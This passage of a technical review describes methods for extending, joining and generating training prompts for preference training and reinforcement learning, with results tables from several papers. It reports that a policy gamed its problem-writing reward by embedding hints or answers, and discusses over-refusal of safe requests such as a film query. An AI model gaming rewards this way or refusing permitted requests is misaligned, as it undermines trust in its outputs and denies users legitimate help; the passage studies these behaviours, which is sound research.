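A sixth operation is to write a new prompt of similar difficulty. In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024), the new prompt should be in the same domain and "even more rare". Here, that might be a handover note about a dispute with a supplier. This widens the range of subjects without making the task harder.

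The right way to extend a task depends on its subject. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that stricter limits on running time make sense for a programming task but not for a chat. It instead asks the model to list ways to complicate the particular instruction, plan a rewrite, carry it out, and correct anything unreasonable.

In preference training, a new constraint can reverse the old preference label, so a developer usually has to generate and score new responses.

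### Choosing which prompts to extend

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, brought Evol-Instruct into preference training with a method called eva. They describe training as a game between a creator, which writes prompts, and a solver, the policy that answers them. The creator concentrates on prompts where the solver seems to have the most to gain.

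The ideal measure of that potential is regret, the difference between the reward that the best possible policy would earn on a prompt and the reward that the current policy earns. Nobody knows the best policy, so eva samples several responses $y_i$ and uses the gap between the best and the worst:

$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)$$

With DPO, one round of eva works as follows:

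1. The solver writes six responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and a reward model scores them.
2. The creator draws a quarter of the prompts, with probabilities proportional to their gaps.
3. A language model rewrites each selected prompt four times with Evol-Instruct.
4. A new training set combines 80% rewritten prompts with 20% originals.
5. The solver writes six responses to each prompt in the new set. The best and worst become a preference pair, and DPO trains on the pairs.

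A prompt whose scores run from 1 to 4 is three times as likely to be drawn as one whose scores run from 2 to 3. A prompt that is much too easy or much too hard tends to have a small gap between its highest and lowest scores, because all six responses are about equally good or equally bad.

Errors in the reward model can also create a gap. Suppose six responses are equally good, but the reward model's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is then about 2.5 points. The method may therefore favour prompts that the reward model scores erratically, which are poor prompts to train on. Ye and colleagues treat the reward model as always right, though they note that it may need retraining as the prompts become less like its training data.

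### Results in preference training

Ye and colleagues started with Gemma-2-9B-it, an open model from Google, and prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained the model on 10,000 original prompts, then ran a second round with either evolved prompts or another 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, most of them written by people. They used DPO and three related algorithms that also learn directly from comparisons between responses.

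The table shows results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. A newer GPT-4 model compared the policy's responses with those of an older GPT-4 model, and each figure is the percentage of comparisons the policy won. The untrained policy scored 41.3%.

| Algorithm | First round only | Second round, evolved prompts | Second round, new human prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
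| SPPO | 55.7% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| SimPO | 52.3% | 60.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 60.3% | 57.2% |

The improvement over the first round includes the effect of extra training, so comparing the last two columns is fairer. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points. Evolved prompts were as good as new human ones with DPO and SPPO, and only with SimPO was the difference large enough to stand out from that error.

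Longer answers probably explain part of the improvement. After the second round with evolved prompts, the DPO policy's answers to Arena-Hard were 13% longer on average, and judges tend to prefer long answers. On AlpacaEval, the second round raised the policy's win rate from 51.7% to 55.5%, but only from 55.0% to 55.4% when corrected for length. Scores on tests with fixed answers, including school mathematics and general knowledge, also barely changed.

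The evidence for extending tasks is stronger when the policy generates new responses throughout training. Ye and colleagues tested this with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that, like GRPO, compares several responses to one prompt. Replacing some original prompts with evolved ones, while keeping the total at 10,000, raised the Arena-Hard score from 52.6% to 57.3%. With 30,000 prompts, all derived from the same 10,000 originals, the score reached 62.4%, about the same as the 62.7% from 60,000 human prompts. Here the length-corrected AlpacaEval score also rose, from 54.2% to 61.0%, so longer answers can't fully explain the gains.

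### Selection or rewriting?

eva both selects prompts and rewrites them. Ye and colleagues separated the two steps by changing the second round of DPO:

| Prompts in the second round | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6% |
| Originals with large gaps, not rewritten | 55.3% |
| Originals with small gaps, rewritten | 52.3% |
| Originals chosen at random, rewritten | 57.5% |
| Originals with large gaps, rewritten | 60.1% |

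Rewriting prompts seems to help more than selecting them. The comparison isn't perfectly balanced, because the run without rewriting used only the selected subset, which had fewer distinct prompts. But rewriting the wrong prompts barely helped, which suggests that extending a prompt does little if the policy's responses to the original hardly differ in quality.

It is less certain that the gap is a better guide than random choice, because the difference of 2.6 points is within the margin of error. Choosing prompts by the variance of their rewards gave only 54.8%, worse than random choice, even though variance and the gap both measure how spread out the scores are. For six scores with a gap of $R$, the variance must lie between $R^2/12$ and $R^2/4$. Either the exact weighting matters a great deal, or runs like these differ by several points for other reasons.

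### Adding hints only during training

Another approach extends a prompt to obtain better responses, then trains the policy to give those responses without the extension. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call their version JODP in *Joint Optimization of Training Data and Policy in RLHF*. One of their examples is "Could you tell me where I can find A Murder of Crows?" The user wants a film, but a cautious model may lecture the user about piracy or refuse because of the title. Extending the prompt with a hint to take care with risky questions but still try to help makes a useful answer more likely.

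The policy writes its own hints. It answers the prompt $P$ with a hint $S$ in front, but the reward model scores the answer as a response to $P$ alone, and the update raises or lowers the answer's probability under $P$ alone. To decide which hints to use, the method keeps the average reward $\bar R(S)$ that each has earned and picks those with the highest value of

$$\bar R(S) + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n(S)}}$$

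where $n(S)$ is the number of times the method has used that hint, $N$ is the total for all hints, and $c$ controls how much it explores. With $c = 1$ and $N = 100$, a hint with 50 uses gets a bonus of 0.43 and one with 2 uses gets 2.15, so a promising hint isn't abandoned after one bad result.

Every answer is scored against the original prompt, so answers produced with different hints can share a GRPO group. However, the update treats these answers as if the policy had written them without a hint, even though some may have been very unlikely without one. The paper describes the training as on-policy but includes no correction for this difference.

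Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen models on 2,000 safety prompts, using a reward model and 16 responses per prompt. The comparison with ordinary GRPO held the prompts and the number of responses fixed, and the hints added less than 1% to the computing time, so extra training can't explain the result. XSTest measures both refusals of safe requests and compliance with unsafe ones. Its combined score is 100 minus the two error rates:

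| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 73.7 | 77.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 78.0 | 74.5 | 81.1 |

These gains come from a small number of answers. XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, so the 3.4-point advantage on Qwen3-4B amounts to six fewer refusals of safe requests and two fewer harmful answers. The Qwen2.5 result needs checking because its refusal and compliance rates on safe prompts, and its compliance rate on unsafe ones, are identical to Qwen3-4B's. On MT-Bench, which tests general helpfulness, hints raised the win rate against the untrained model from 55.1% to 56.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 54.9% to 60.6% for Qwen3-8B.

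An answer that earns a higher reward also isn't always better. Yu and colleagues trained a model to be warm, funny and concise, once with hints and once without. When asked where to have a sick dog put down, the model trained with hints gave two kind sentences about talking to a vet, while the one trained without them began listing places that could do it. The second answer fits the training goal less well but comes closer to what the user asked.

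### Joining two problems into one

*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends problems that have checkable answers by joining two of them, so that the answer to the first supplies a number that the second needs.

One of their examples begins with a physics question: if a force of 50 newtons gives an object an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, what is its mass? The answer is 25 kilograms. The second question concerns three complex numbers with absolute values of 2, 3 and 4, and its answer is 87. To join them, a language model makes three changes:

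1. It gives the first answer a name: let $X$ be the mass in kilograms.
2. It replaces a number in the second question with a variable, so the first absolute value is now $n$ instead of 2.
3. It states how they are related: $n$ is 23 less than $X$.

A model that finds the right mass gets $n = 2$, and the final answer is still 87, so the existing answer to the second question can be used to check responses to the new problem. Repeating the process joins three or more problems.

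Xu and colleagues paired each of about 12,000 mathematics problems with 20 randomly chosen first problems. After filtering, 199,000 joined problems remained. They trained four Qwen3 base models using GRPO with verifiable rewards, with the same number of updates for each dataset. The table gives average accuracy on four competition-level mathematics benchmarks and two benchmarks that also cover other subjects.

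| Model | 12,000 originals | 12,000 joined problems | 199,000 joined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 28.1% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| 8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 34.9% |
| 14B | 37.5% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| 30B | 29.2% | 40.7% | 39.7% |

Joined problems helped at every model size, and most of the gain came without increasing the number of training prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but that pattern depends heavily on the 30B model, which did worse than the 8B model after training on the original problems. Its gain of more than 10 points may be due more to this poor baseline than to its size. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since three runs with different random seeds gave similar results.

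The benefit also depends on how subjects are combined. The next table shows what happened when Xu and colleagues added physics to the 4B model's training.

| Training problems | Mathematics | Other benchmarks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 16.6% | 51.2% | 28.1% |
| Mathematics and physics, mixed | 14.1% | 52.0% | 26.8% |
| Mathematics, then physics | 17.7% | 53.3% | 29.5% |
| Two mathematics problems joined | 20.2% | 53.9% | 31.4% |
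| Physics joined to mathematics | 21.6% | 54.7% | 32.6% |

Training on physics problems joined to mathematics problems worked much better than training on the two subjects as separate problems. Most of that gain had already come from joining mathematics problems to each other, and physics added 1.2 points. The joined sets were also much larger than the set of separate problems. In a smaller experiment on several sciences with 10,000 training prompts, joining problems raised overall accuracy from 23.0% to 25.7%.

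### More training, new content or better-matched difficulty?

An extended prompt might help because it comes with more training, because it contains something new, or because its difficulty suits the model better. GRPO makes the last idea easy to quantify. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of $G$ independent attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

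$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

A group of sampled answers gives a training signal only if it contains both right and wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem 95% of the time, a group of eight answers has about a 34% chance of containing both. Joining two such problems lowers the success rate to about 90%, if errors on the two are independent, and raises that chance to 56%.

Policies soon run out of training problems they can learn from. When Xu and colleagues trained the 4B model on the original problems, the share it solved in all eight attempts passed 50% within 50 steps and settled around 75%, leaving only about 3,000 of the 12,000 problems for it to learn from.

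They then tested the explanations by changing how they combined the problems. All these runs used the 4B model, and the joined sets were the same size as the original one:

| Training problems | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Originals | 28.1% |
| Two problems in one prompt, not linked | 24.8% |
| Two problems joined, first answer supplied | 28.0% |
| Two problems joined | 30.3% |
| Three problems joined | 29.8% |

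The numbers of prompts and updates were equal, so neither can explain the gain. Putting two problems in one prompt can't explain it either, since unlinked pairs did harm. The benefit disappeared when the prompt supplied the first answer, which keeps nearly all the content but removes the need to work that answer out. The remaining alternative is that joined problems need longer solutions, so the same number of updates may involve more computation.

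Another experiment makes new content an unlikely explanation. Xu and colleagues took a partly trained model and kept only the 7,200 problems that it solved every time. Further training on these problems, with up to 32 attempts at each to find a failure, raised overall accuracy from 22.2% to 22.6%. Training on joined versions raised it to 24.9%. The model could already solve each part, so the new element was solving both and carrying a number from one to the other. Among 40 joined problems that a model got wrong despite solving both parts separately, 22 errors were in this link, compared with 7 after training on joined problems.

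The match in difficulty does not need to be precise. An adaptive version that replaced a problem with a joined one only after the policy solved it every time scored 30.4%, about the same as joining problems at random. Ordering the problems seems to help more. Training the 4B model on single problems, then pairs, then sets of three brought it to 36.4%. This schedule involved more training in total, but each stage began only after the previous one had stopped helping.

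Self-play with variational problem synthesis (SvS), by contrast, changes a problem without necessarily making it harder. *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the policy solve a problem and then write a new one from its own correct solution. The new problem should have the same answer as the original, so it can be checked against the original answer. The method uses only problems that the policy sometimes solves but often gets wrong, and it also rewards the policy for writing good problems.

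Liang and colleagues compared SvS with several simpler changes, using a 32B model and verifiable rewards. The scores are averages over six difficult mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | One attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22.5% | 44.6% |
| Original problems, longer training | 24.6% | 46.3% |
| Extra attempts at problems the policy often fails | 21.7% | 50.9% |
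| New versions of easier problems | 22.8% | 42.8% |
| New versions of problems the policy often fails | 27.9% | 53.1% |

Training for longer, to match the number of problem–solution pairs in SvS, accounts for about 2 of the 5.4 points gained when the model is tested with a single attempt. Extra attempts at hard problems during training account for none of that gain, but for most of the gain when the model is tested with 32 attempts. New versions of problems therefore teach something that practice on the right problems does not, though only if those problems are hard enough. Liang and colleagues used scores on two of the six benchmarks to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the figures are somewhat inflated.

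The explanation based on difficulty fits both the failure with easier problems and the success of Composition-RL, which improved a model using problems that it always solved. A new version of an easy problem is usually still easy, but joining two easy problems makes a harder one.

Part of the gain from SvS comes from learning to write problems, which is a new task. When Liang and colleagues used only 20% of the problem-writing examples, accuracy stayed about the same on benchmarks whose answers are whole numbers, as they are in training, but was clearly lower on other benchmarks.

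The preference experiments can't separate the explanations as well. The RLOO comparison held the number of prompts at 10,000, so more training is an unlikely explanation there. But Evol-Instruct changes content and difficulty together. In eva's first round, another model's average rating of the prompts' complexity rose from 2.9 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Over later rounds, the mix of subjects shifted towards mathematics and programming. A test like the one with the supplied answer would need pairs of extended prompts that cover the same subjects but differ in difficulty.

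### When an extended prompt goes wrong

A policy that writes its own problems may learn to exploit the reward. At first, SvS rewarded any new problem for which at least one attempt produced the original answer. The policy then filled its problems with hints or included the answer. Liang and colleagues changed the reward to count only problems that the policy solved only some of the time, which excludes problems that give away the answer and those for which no attempt produces the expected answer.

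This rule doesn't prove that the expected answer is right. Suppose the original answer is 12, but the correct answer to the new problem is 15. If the policy misreads the problem in three of eight attempts and answers 12, the problem passes the test and training rewards the misreading.

In Composition-RL, the model that joins the problems also checks each step, for example by calculating the value that should pass from the first problem to the second. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which fewer than 2% of problems were still faulty after such checks, but did not have people audit their own set. Their grading program was unreliable on physics answers, so they dropped every physics problem on which a strong model appeared to fail all eight attempts. This cut the set from about 23,000 problems to 8,200 and probably removed some that were simply difficult.

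Keeping the original answers also preserves whatever they have in common, and a model can learn that pattern even when the questions vary. In one of the SvS training sets, every answer was a whole number. After SvS training on that set, the 32B model scored 75.6% on MATH-500, which has many other kinds of answer, compared with 87.0% after ordinary training. Adding 8,000 problems with more varied answers brought the score to 88.6%.

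Repeated rewriting can lose the original task. One of eva's examples starts as a request for a C# program that coordinates database transactions. By the fourth rewrite, it asks for a flowchart and a Java program for managing online services. This change is harmless as long as the developer collects new responses.

Extensions can also make a prompt too hard. If the policy solves each of two problems 20% of the time, eight attempts at one of them have an 83% chance of giving a training signal. For the joined problem, the success rate is about 4% and the chance of a signal falls to 28%. When Xu and colleagues joined pairs of hard problems, the share of problems that a model failed on every attempt rose from 6% to 27%. Such prompts waste computation, but with verifiable rewards they don't push the policy in a wrong direction.

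A reward model gives no such protection. Suppose an extended prompt asks for a 20-word summary that explains seven deadlines. Every response will fail, but the reward model will still score some failures above others. DPO will train on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, and GRPO can magnify small differences in score. The policy will learn to invent deadlines if the reward model scores a summary with a shorter, made-up list higher than one that states the limit is impossible to meet.

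## How are prompts on new topics made, and do they help?

Paraphrases and extended tasks usually stay close to the subjects of the original prompts. To cover new subjects, developers collect prompts from users or have a language model write them. In preference training, these prompts have improved responses on the topics they cover, although the most informative experiment also changed the supervised fine-tuning. There is much less evidence that they help with subjects absent from both the original and new prompts.

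### Examples, topic lists and user logs

The simplest method, few-shot generation, is to show a language model a few existing prompts and ask for more. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used eight examples at a time, six written by people and two by the model. The generated prompts covered much the same topics as the human-written ones, as the researchers intended. This is a weakness for a developer who wants new topics, because a model shown eight office requests will usually write another office request.

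A topic list gives the developer more control. Fifty subjects and twenty kinds of task make 1,000 combinations, and writing ten prompts for each gives 10,000 prompts. Combining "medicine" with "summarise" could produce the request to summarise a laboratory result for a patient. A related method is to describe a persona, such as a nurse on a night shift, and ask what that person might want from a chatbot. *Tulu 3* used personas for some of its prompts. A persona supplies a situation as well as a subject, so a nurse and a worried patient lead to different prompts about the same test. But both methods require a person or a model to think of the topic or persona first.

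Logs of real conversations contain requests that nobody would think to list. Yuan and colleagues consider real users the ideal source of prompts and generated theirs in advance only to save time. However, a random sample of logs contains mostly common requests. If a topic accounts for one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. A developer looking for rare topics therefore has to sort the logs by subject before sampling. The developer also has to remove private information.

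### Clusters, duplicates and test questions

Generated prompts tend to cluster around a few subjects and phrasings, so the number of topics in a set can be misleading. A better measure, borrowed from ecology, takes account of each topic's share $p_i$ of the prompts:

$$n_{\text{topics}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

If 100 topics have equal shares, the result is 100. If one topic has half the prompts and the other 99 share the rest equally, the result is about 4.

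Removing near-duplicates helps, but the usual similarity measures can miss some near-duplicates and flag prompts that are actually different. Yuan and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both prompts, allowing gaps. If that sequence has $L$ words and the prompts have $m$ and $n$ words, a common version of the score is $2L/(m+n)$. The table compares three prompts with "Summarise this email for my manager".

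| Prompt | Shared words in order | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this letter for my manager" | 5 | 0.83 |
| "Summarise this laboratory result for the patient" | 3 | 0.46 |
| "Please condense the email below so that I can send it to my manager" | 3 | 0.30 |

A filter that removes everything scoring above 0.7 would remove only the letter. The last prompt is the same request as the original, but it scores lower than the prompt on a new topic.

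Embeddings are better at recognising paraphrases, but they can also group prompts that merely look alike. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) describe building Guru, a collection of problems with verifiable rewards in six domains. They found that embeddings and measures of word overlap both flagged different problems as duplicates, for example because the problems shared an opening or a template. They removed a problem only if its entire text appeared inside another, a rule that would miss reworded copies. It still removed 27.2% of the mathematics problems and 7.5% of the coding problems, because many public datasets draw on the same sources.

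Developers also have to compare new prompts with their test questions, because a model asked for a new prompt may reproduce a benchmark question from its original training. A leaked test question can make memorisation look like transfer to a new subject, while an ordinary duplicate only wastes a little computation. It therefore makes sense to filter more aggressively against test questions than against other training prompts, even if this removes some harmless prompts.

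Further filtering can remove most of the problems on a new topic. Guru started with about 685,000 examples and ended with 92,000, and its science problems fell from 232,000 to 3,600. Among other things, Cheng and colleagues dropped problems that a weak model solved in at least 15 of 16 attempts and problems that a stronger model never solved, which were often faulty. They found that filtering by difficulty improved results within a domain but harmed transfer to others.

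### Generated prompts as a substitute for human ones

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, started with 137,000 prompts from conversations between paid crowdworkers and language models. It then generated another 369,000 by showing a large model about ten good human-written queries at a time. In RLHF, the policy learned about as much from a given number of generated prompts as from the same number of human ones. Anthropic combined the two sets to increase diversity.

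This is good evidence that generated prompts can replace human-written ones when a reward model is available to score the responses. It doesn't show whether the training transfers to new topics, because the generated prompts imitated the existing ones. A policy could learn equally well from both sets and still fail on a subject that neither contains. Equal efficiency also doesn't show that the mixture works better than the same number of prompts from one source.

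Bai and colleagues also found that human-written training prompts can differ from real use in ways other than topic. In their setup, a prompt included the earlier conversation, which other models had helped to write, and the policy wrote only the next response. When crowdworkers later talked to the policies, the policies improved much less than the reward model's scores on held-out prompts had predicted. The difference between stored and live conversations explained a significant part of the prediction error. New prompts on the right subjects may therefore still prepare a policy poorly for long conversations.

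Later in 2022, Anthropic used model-written prompts again in Constitutional AI, this time including prompts meant to provoke harmful responses. A language model, rather than people, judged which responses were less harmful.

### Self-Rewarding Language Models

Yuan and colleagues went further and had the policy judge its own responses. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written prompts and responses and 1,630 examples of how to grade a response. Each round of preference training then had four steps:

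1. Take new prompts from a pool that a separate, fixed model had generated from examples.
2. Have the policy write four responses to each prompt.
3. Have the policy grade each response three times on a five-point scale and average the grades. A response earns points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
4. Pair the best response with the worst, discard ties, and train on the pairs with DPO.

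The first round used 3,964 pairs. The improved policy then wrote and graded the responses for the second round, which used 6,942 pairs. GPT-4 compared the resulting models on 256 test prompts. The baseline in the table is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on only the 3,200 human-written examples. The remaining comparisons were ties. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Against the baseline | Against the previous model | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
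|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 30.5% won, 30.9% lost | – | 9.9% |
| After one round | 49.2% won, 14.5% lost | 55.5% won, 11.7% lost | 15.4% |
| After two rounds | 62.5% won, 9.8% lost | 47.7% won, 12.5% lost | 20.4% |

The model also became a slightly better judge. Its agreement with human rankings of response pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. The average response also became 2.3 times as long, which probably accounts for some of the model's wins. The researchers themselves compared responses to 50 of the prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and they too preferred the later models.

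The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On MT-Bench, which grades responses out of 10, the average for those subjects rose from 3.83 to 4.17 over the two rounds, while the average for other subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the human-written prompts contained too little reasoning. The generated prompts resembled the human-written ones, so generating thousands more would not have fixed this.

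They also tried adding only the best examples to the supervised training data, using the 11,254 with a perfect score of 5 in the policy's grades. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, so adding new prompts with apparently excellent responses did not help by itself. The DPO models also learned from the worse response to each prompt, and the contrast between better and worse responses seems to have been essential.

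The experiment can't show how much the new prompts contributed to the DPO gains, because each round also introduced new responses and preference training on the differences between them, and the second round had a better judge and more pairs. The policy might have improved just as much by training on new responses to the original human-written prompts. Testing this would require running the same procedure twice with equal numbers of pairs, once with new responses to the original prompts and once with responses to generated ones.

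New prompts also help little if the judge gives the responses the same score. When Yuan and colleagues left out the grading examples, most responses scored 4, and the same number of generated prompts gave only 541 pairs in the first round. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a similar problem in *Just Say What You Want* when they applied the method to Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, using prompts from UltraFeedback. About 80% of the responses scored 4. If each of four responses independently has an 80% chance of that score, all four will tie at 4 on 41% of prompts. The model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 hardly changed over three rounds, going from 19.9% to 20.8% and then 19.7%.

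### Preference training on one topic, testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested transfer between topics more directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. One of their tasks was to summarise informal Reddit posts and formal news articles. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one kind of text, then had GPT-5-nano compare its summaries of both kinds with human-written ones.

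In some runs, people provided the preference labels. In others, a larger "teacher" model wrote a new summary for each text, which was labeled as better than the dataset's own. The table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one. Each DPO run started from a model fine-tuned on the same kind of data.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
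| None | 45.0% | 16.0% |
| Reddit, human data, DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Reddit, teacher data, supervised only | 72.4% | 44.2% |
| Reddit, teacher data, DPO | 90.5% | 62.9% |
| News, teacher data, supervised only | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| News, teacher data, DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |

Training on Reddit posts clearly helped with news too. But with the same teacher and DPO, training on news articles raised the news score by another 15.6 points. The amount of data probably doesn't explain this gain, since DPO with only a tenth of the news data still scored 77.1%.

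Karouzos and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from matching the topic. That seems too strong, because the model trained on news also did better on Reddit posts than the model trained on them. The news articles or the teacher's summaries of them may have been better training material.

The benefit also came from supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. The model trained to imitate the teacher's news summaries scored 83.4% on news before DPO, which lowered the score to 78.5%. With the Reddit data, DPO raised the news score from 44.2% to 62.9%. The experiment supports adding new topics somewhere in training, but it doesn't show that adding them to the preference pairs helps.

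Training on the teacher's summaries also made the model's summaries much more alike. About 10% followed a stock pattern beginning with "The article discusses", close to the teacher's rate of 10.5%. The pattern appeared in only about 0.2% of summaries from the model trained on Reddit posts. The judge compared one summary at a time, so it couldn't penalise this repetition. The summaries stayed more varied when Karouzos and colleagues used PPO or GRPO instead of DPO on the teacher's data.

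A judge can also miss a model's failure to adapt to a new subject. In another test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on questions from an engineering forum and tested them on cooking questions. When asked why people put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one model answered at length about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. The engineering-trained DPO model had a win rate of 61.5% with the standard judge and 57.6% when the judge was instructed to penalise answers in the style of the wrong field. The same instruction raised the win rate of the model trained on cooking questions with the teacher's answers from 75.5% to 79.0%.

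In their safety test, the quality of the reward could easily be mistaken for an effect of topic. With GRPO and a reward model trained on cybercrime prompts, only 39.5% of the policy's responses to prompts about violence were safe, compared with 95.6% when the reward model was trained on the teacher's responses to prompts about violence. But the first policy was also safe on only 43.9% of cybercrime prompts, so its reward model had barely worked even on the topic it was trained on. Most of the difference probably came from the teacher's data being a better signal, not from the change of topic.

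### Equal numbers of problems in different subjects

Experiments with verifiable rewards can compare subjects more cleanly. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with the same settings to train three copies of a 1.5B model, each on 40,000 problems from one area: mathematics, coding, or questions that depend on knowledge of other subjects. They removed overlaps between the training problems and the test questions.

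Training on mathematics improved coding and vice versa, but neither reliably helped with subjects such as law and medicine. Training on the knowledge questions helped somewhat with mathematics and coding, but the gains transferred poorly from one knowledge subject to another. The laboratory result is closer to the knowledge subjects than to mathematics, so prompts about law might not prepare a model for it.

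Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the areas covered by that training and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. The models differed in data, training methods and starting points, so this comparison is weaker evidence about topics than the three matched runs are.

Cheng and colleagues trained models separately on each of Guru's six domains, using 3,000 problems from each. The models improved at mathematics, coding and science even when the training problems came from another domain. They made meaningful gains on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables only when they trained in the same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science before reinforcement learning, so practice on almost anything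 could bring out those abilities. If so, prompts on a new topic help most when the model has seen little of that topic before.

They also trained on all six sets together, but this mixture had 18,000 problems, so the result can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity. A better test would be to train one model on 15,000 problems from a single domain and another on 3,000 from each of five, then test both on the sixth.

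Transfer between domains doesn't follow a simple rule. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average puzzle score from 9.1% to as much as 24.1% but made coding worse. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found a helpful link between mathematics and coding, and Cheng and colleagues found that logic needs its own training. The studies used different starting models and problems, and labels such as "mathematics" and "puzzles" are probably too broad to predict what will transfer.

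The order of topics can also matter. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compared training on several domains at once with training on them one after another, again using reinforcement learning for reasoning. Mixing the domains worked better for science, logic and puzzles, while a well-chosen sequence worked better for mathematics. In each case, the better method could beat training on the tested domain alone.

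## Is it better to add prompts or to add responses to the prompts one has?

Labels and sampled responses take money or computing time, so a developer who adds prompts can usually collect fewer responses to each. The best balance depends on the kind of training. In the one direct test on a reward model, new prompts helped more than extra responses to old ones. New prompts and better responses have improved DPO, but pairing the same responses in more ways has not. In reinforcement learning, most of the benefit of extra responses comes from the first few. One company saw no improvement from five million extra prompts, apparently because its reward model scored the policy's answers too highly.

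### Dividing a fixed labelling budget

Suppose a developer can afford to label 48,000 responses. These could be two responses to each of 24,000 prompts, three to each of 16,000, or four to each of 12,000. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, using prompts from HH-RLHF. That dataset has two responses per prompt, so they had two older language models, Curie and Alpaca, write two more. A reward model then ranked all the responses in place of human annotators.

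They trained two early open models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, with supervised fine-tuning and with preference ranking optimization (PRO). Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate only the top-ranked response. PRO does this too, but it also learns from the rest of the ranking by making each response more likely than those ranked below it. The table shows the average score a second reward model gave the trained models' answers.

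| Method and model | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses each | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses each | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, OPT-1.3B | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| PRO, LLaMA-7B | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Supervised, OPT-1.3B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| Supervised, LLaMA-7B | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Collecting more responses to fewer prompts did better in all four cases, and GPT-4's comparisons of LLaMA-7B's answers gave the same result. With an eighth of the budget, four responses per prompt again did better than two in every case. Adding prompts while keeping the number of responses to each the same also helped, but less. For OPT-1.3B with PRO, going from 12,000 to 24,000 prompts with two responses each raised the score from 52.8 to 53.8, while giving the original 12,000 prompts four responses each raised it to 55.3.

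The design favours extra responses, however. Two responses to a prompt make one comparison, but four make six, so the 12,000 prompts supplied 72,000 comparisons and the 24,000 prompts only 24,000. If annotators charged by the comparison, the budgets would not be equal, because labelling the 12,000 prompts would cost three times as much. The supervised models did not learn from comparisons but still improved, probably because the best of four responses tends to be better than the best of two. The reward model that scored the results may also have had the same biases as the one that ranked the training data, since both came from the OpenAssistant project.

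### Measuring the diversity of prompts

Song and colleagues suspected that the number of prompts is a poor measure of their variety, because large sets contain many near-copies. They proposed this measure instead:

$$d = \frac{\text{distinct word pairs}}{\text{all word pairs}} \times m^{p}$$

A word pair is two neighbouring tokens, which are words or parts of words. $m$ is the number of prompts, and the exponent $p$ makes each additional prompt count for less. Here $p$ is set to 0.5, which gives a square root.

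"Summarise this email for my manager" has five word pairs, all different, so on its own it has a diversity of 1. Adding "Summarise this letter for my manager" lowers the diversity to 0.99, because only seven of the ten pairs are distinct. Adding the request to summarise a laboratory result instead raises it to 1.29, and the paraphrase that begins "Please condense the email below" raises it to 1.34. Like ROUGE-L, the measure detects near-copies but can't distinguish a new topic from a new wording.

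Across training sets of 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, the average reward rose almost in a straight line with $d$. For OPT-1.3B with PRO, the squared error of this fit was less than a quarter of the error with the plain number of prompts. This is weaker support for the measure than it seems, because $\sqrt{m}$ alone might have fitted nearly as well. Like the rewards, it rises more slowly as the sets grow. Song and colleagues don't report that comparison.

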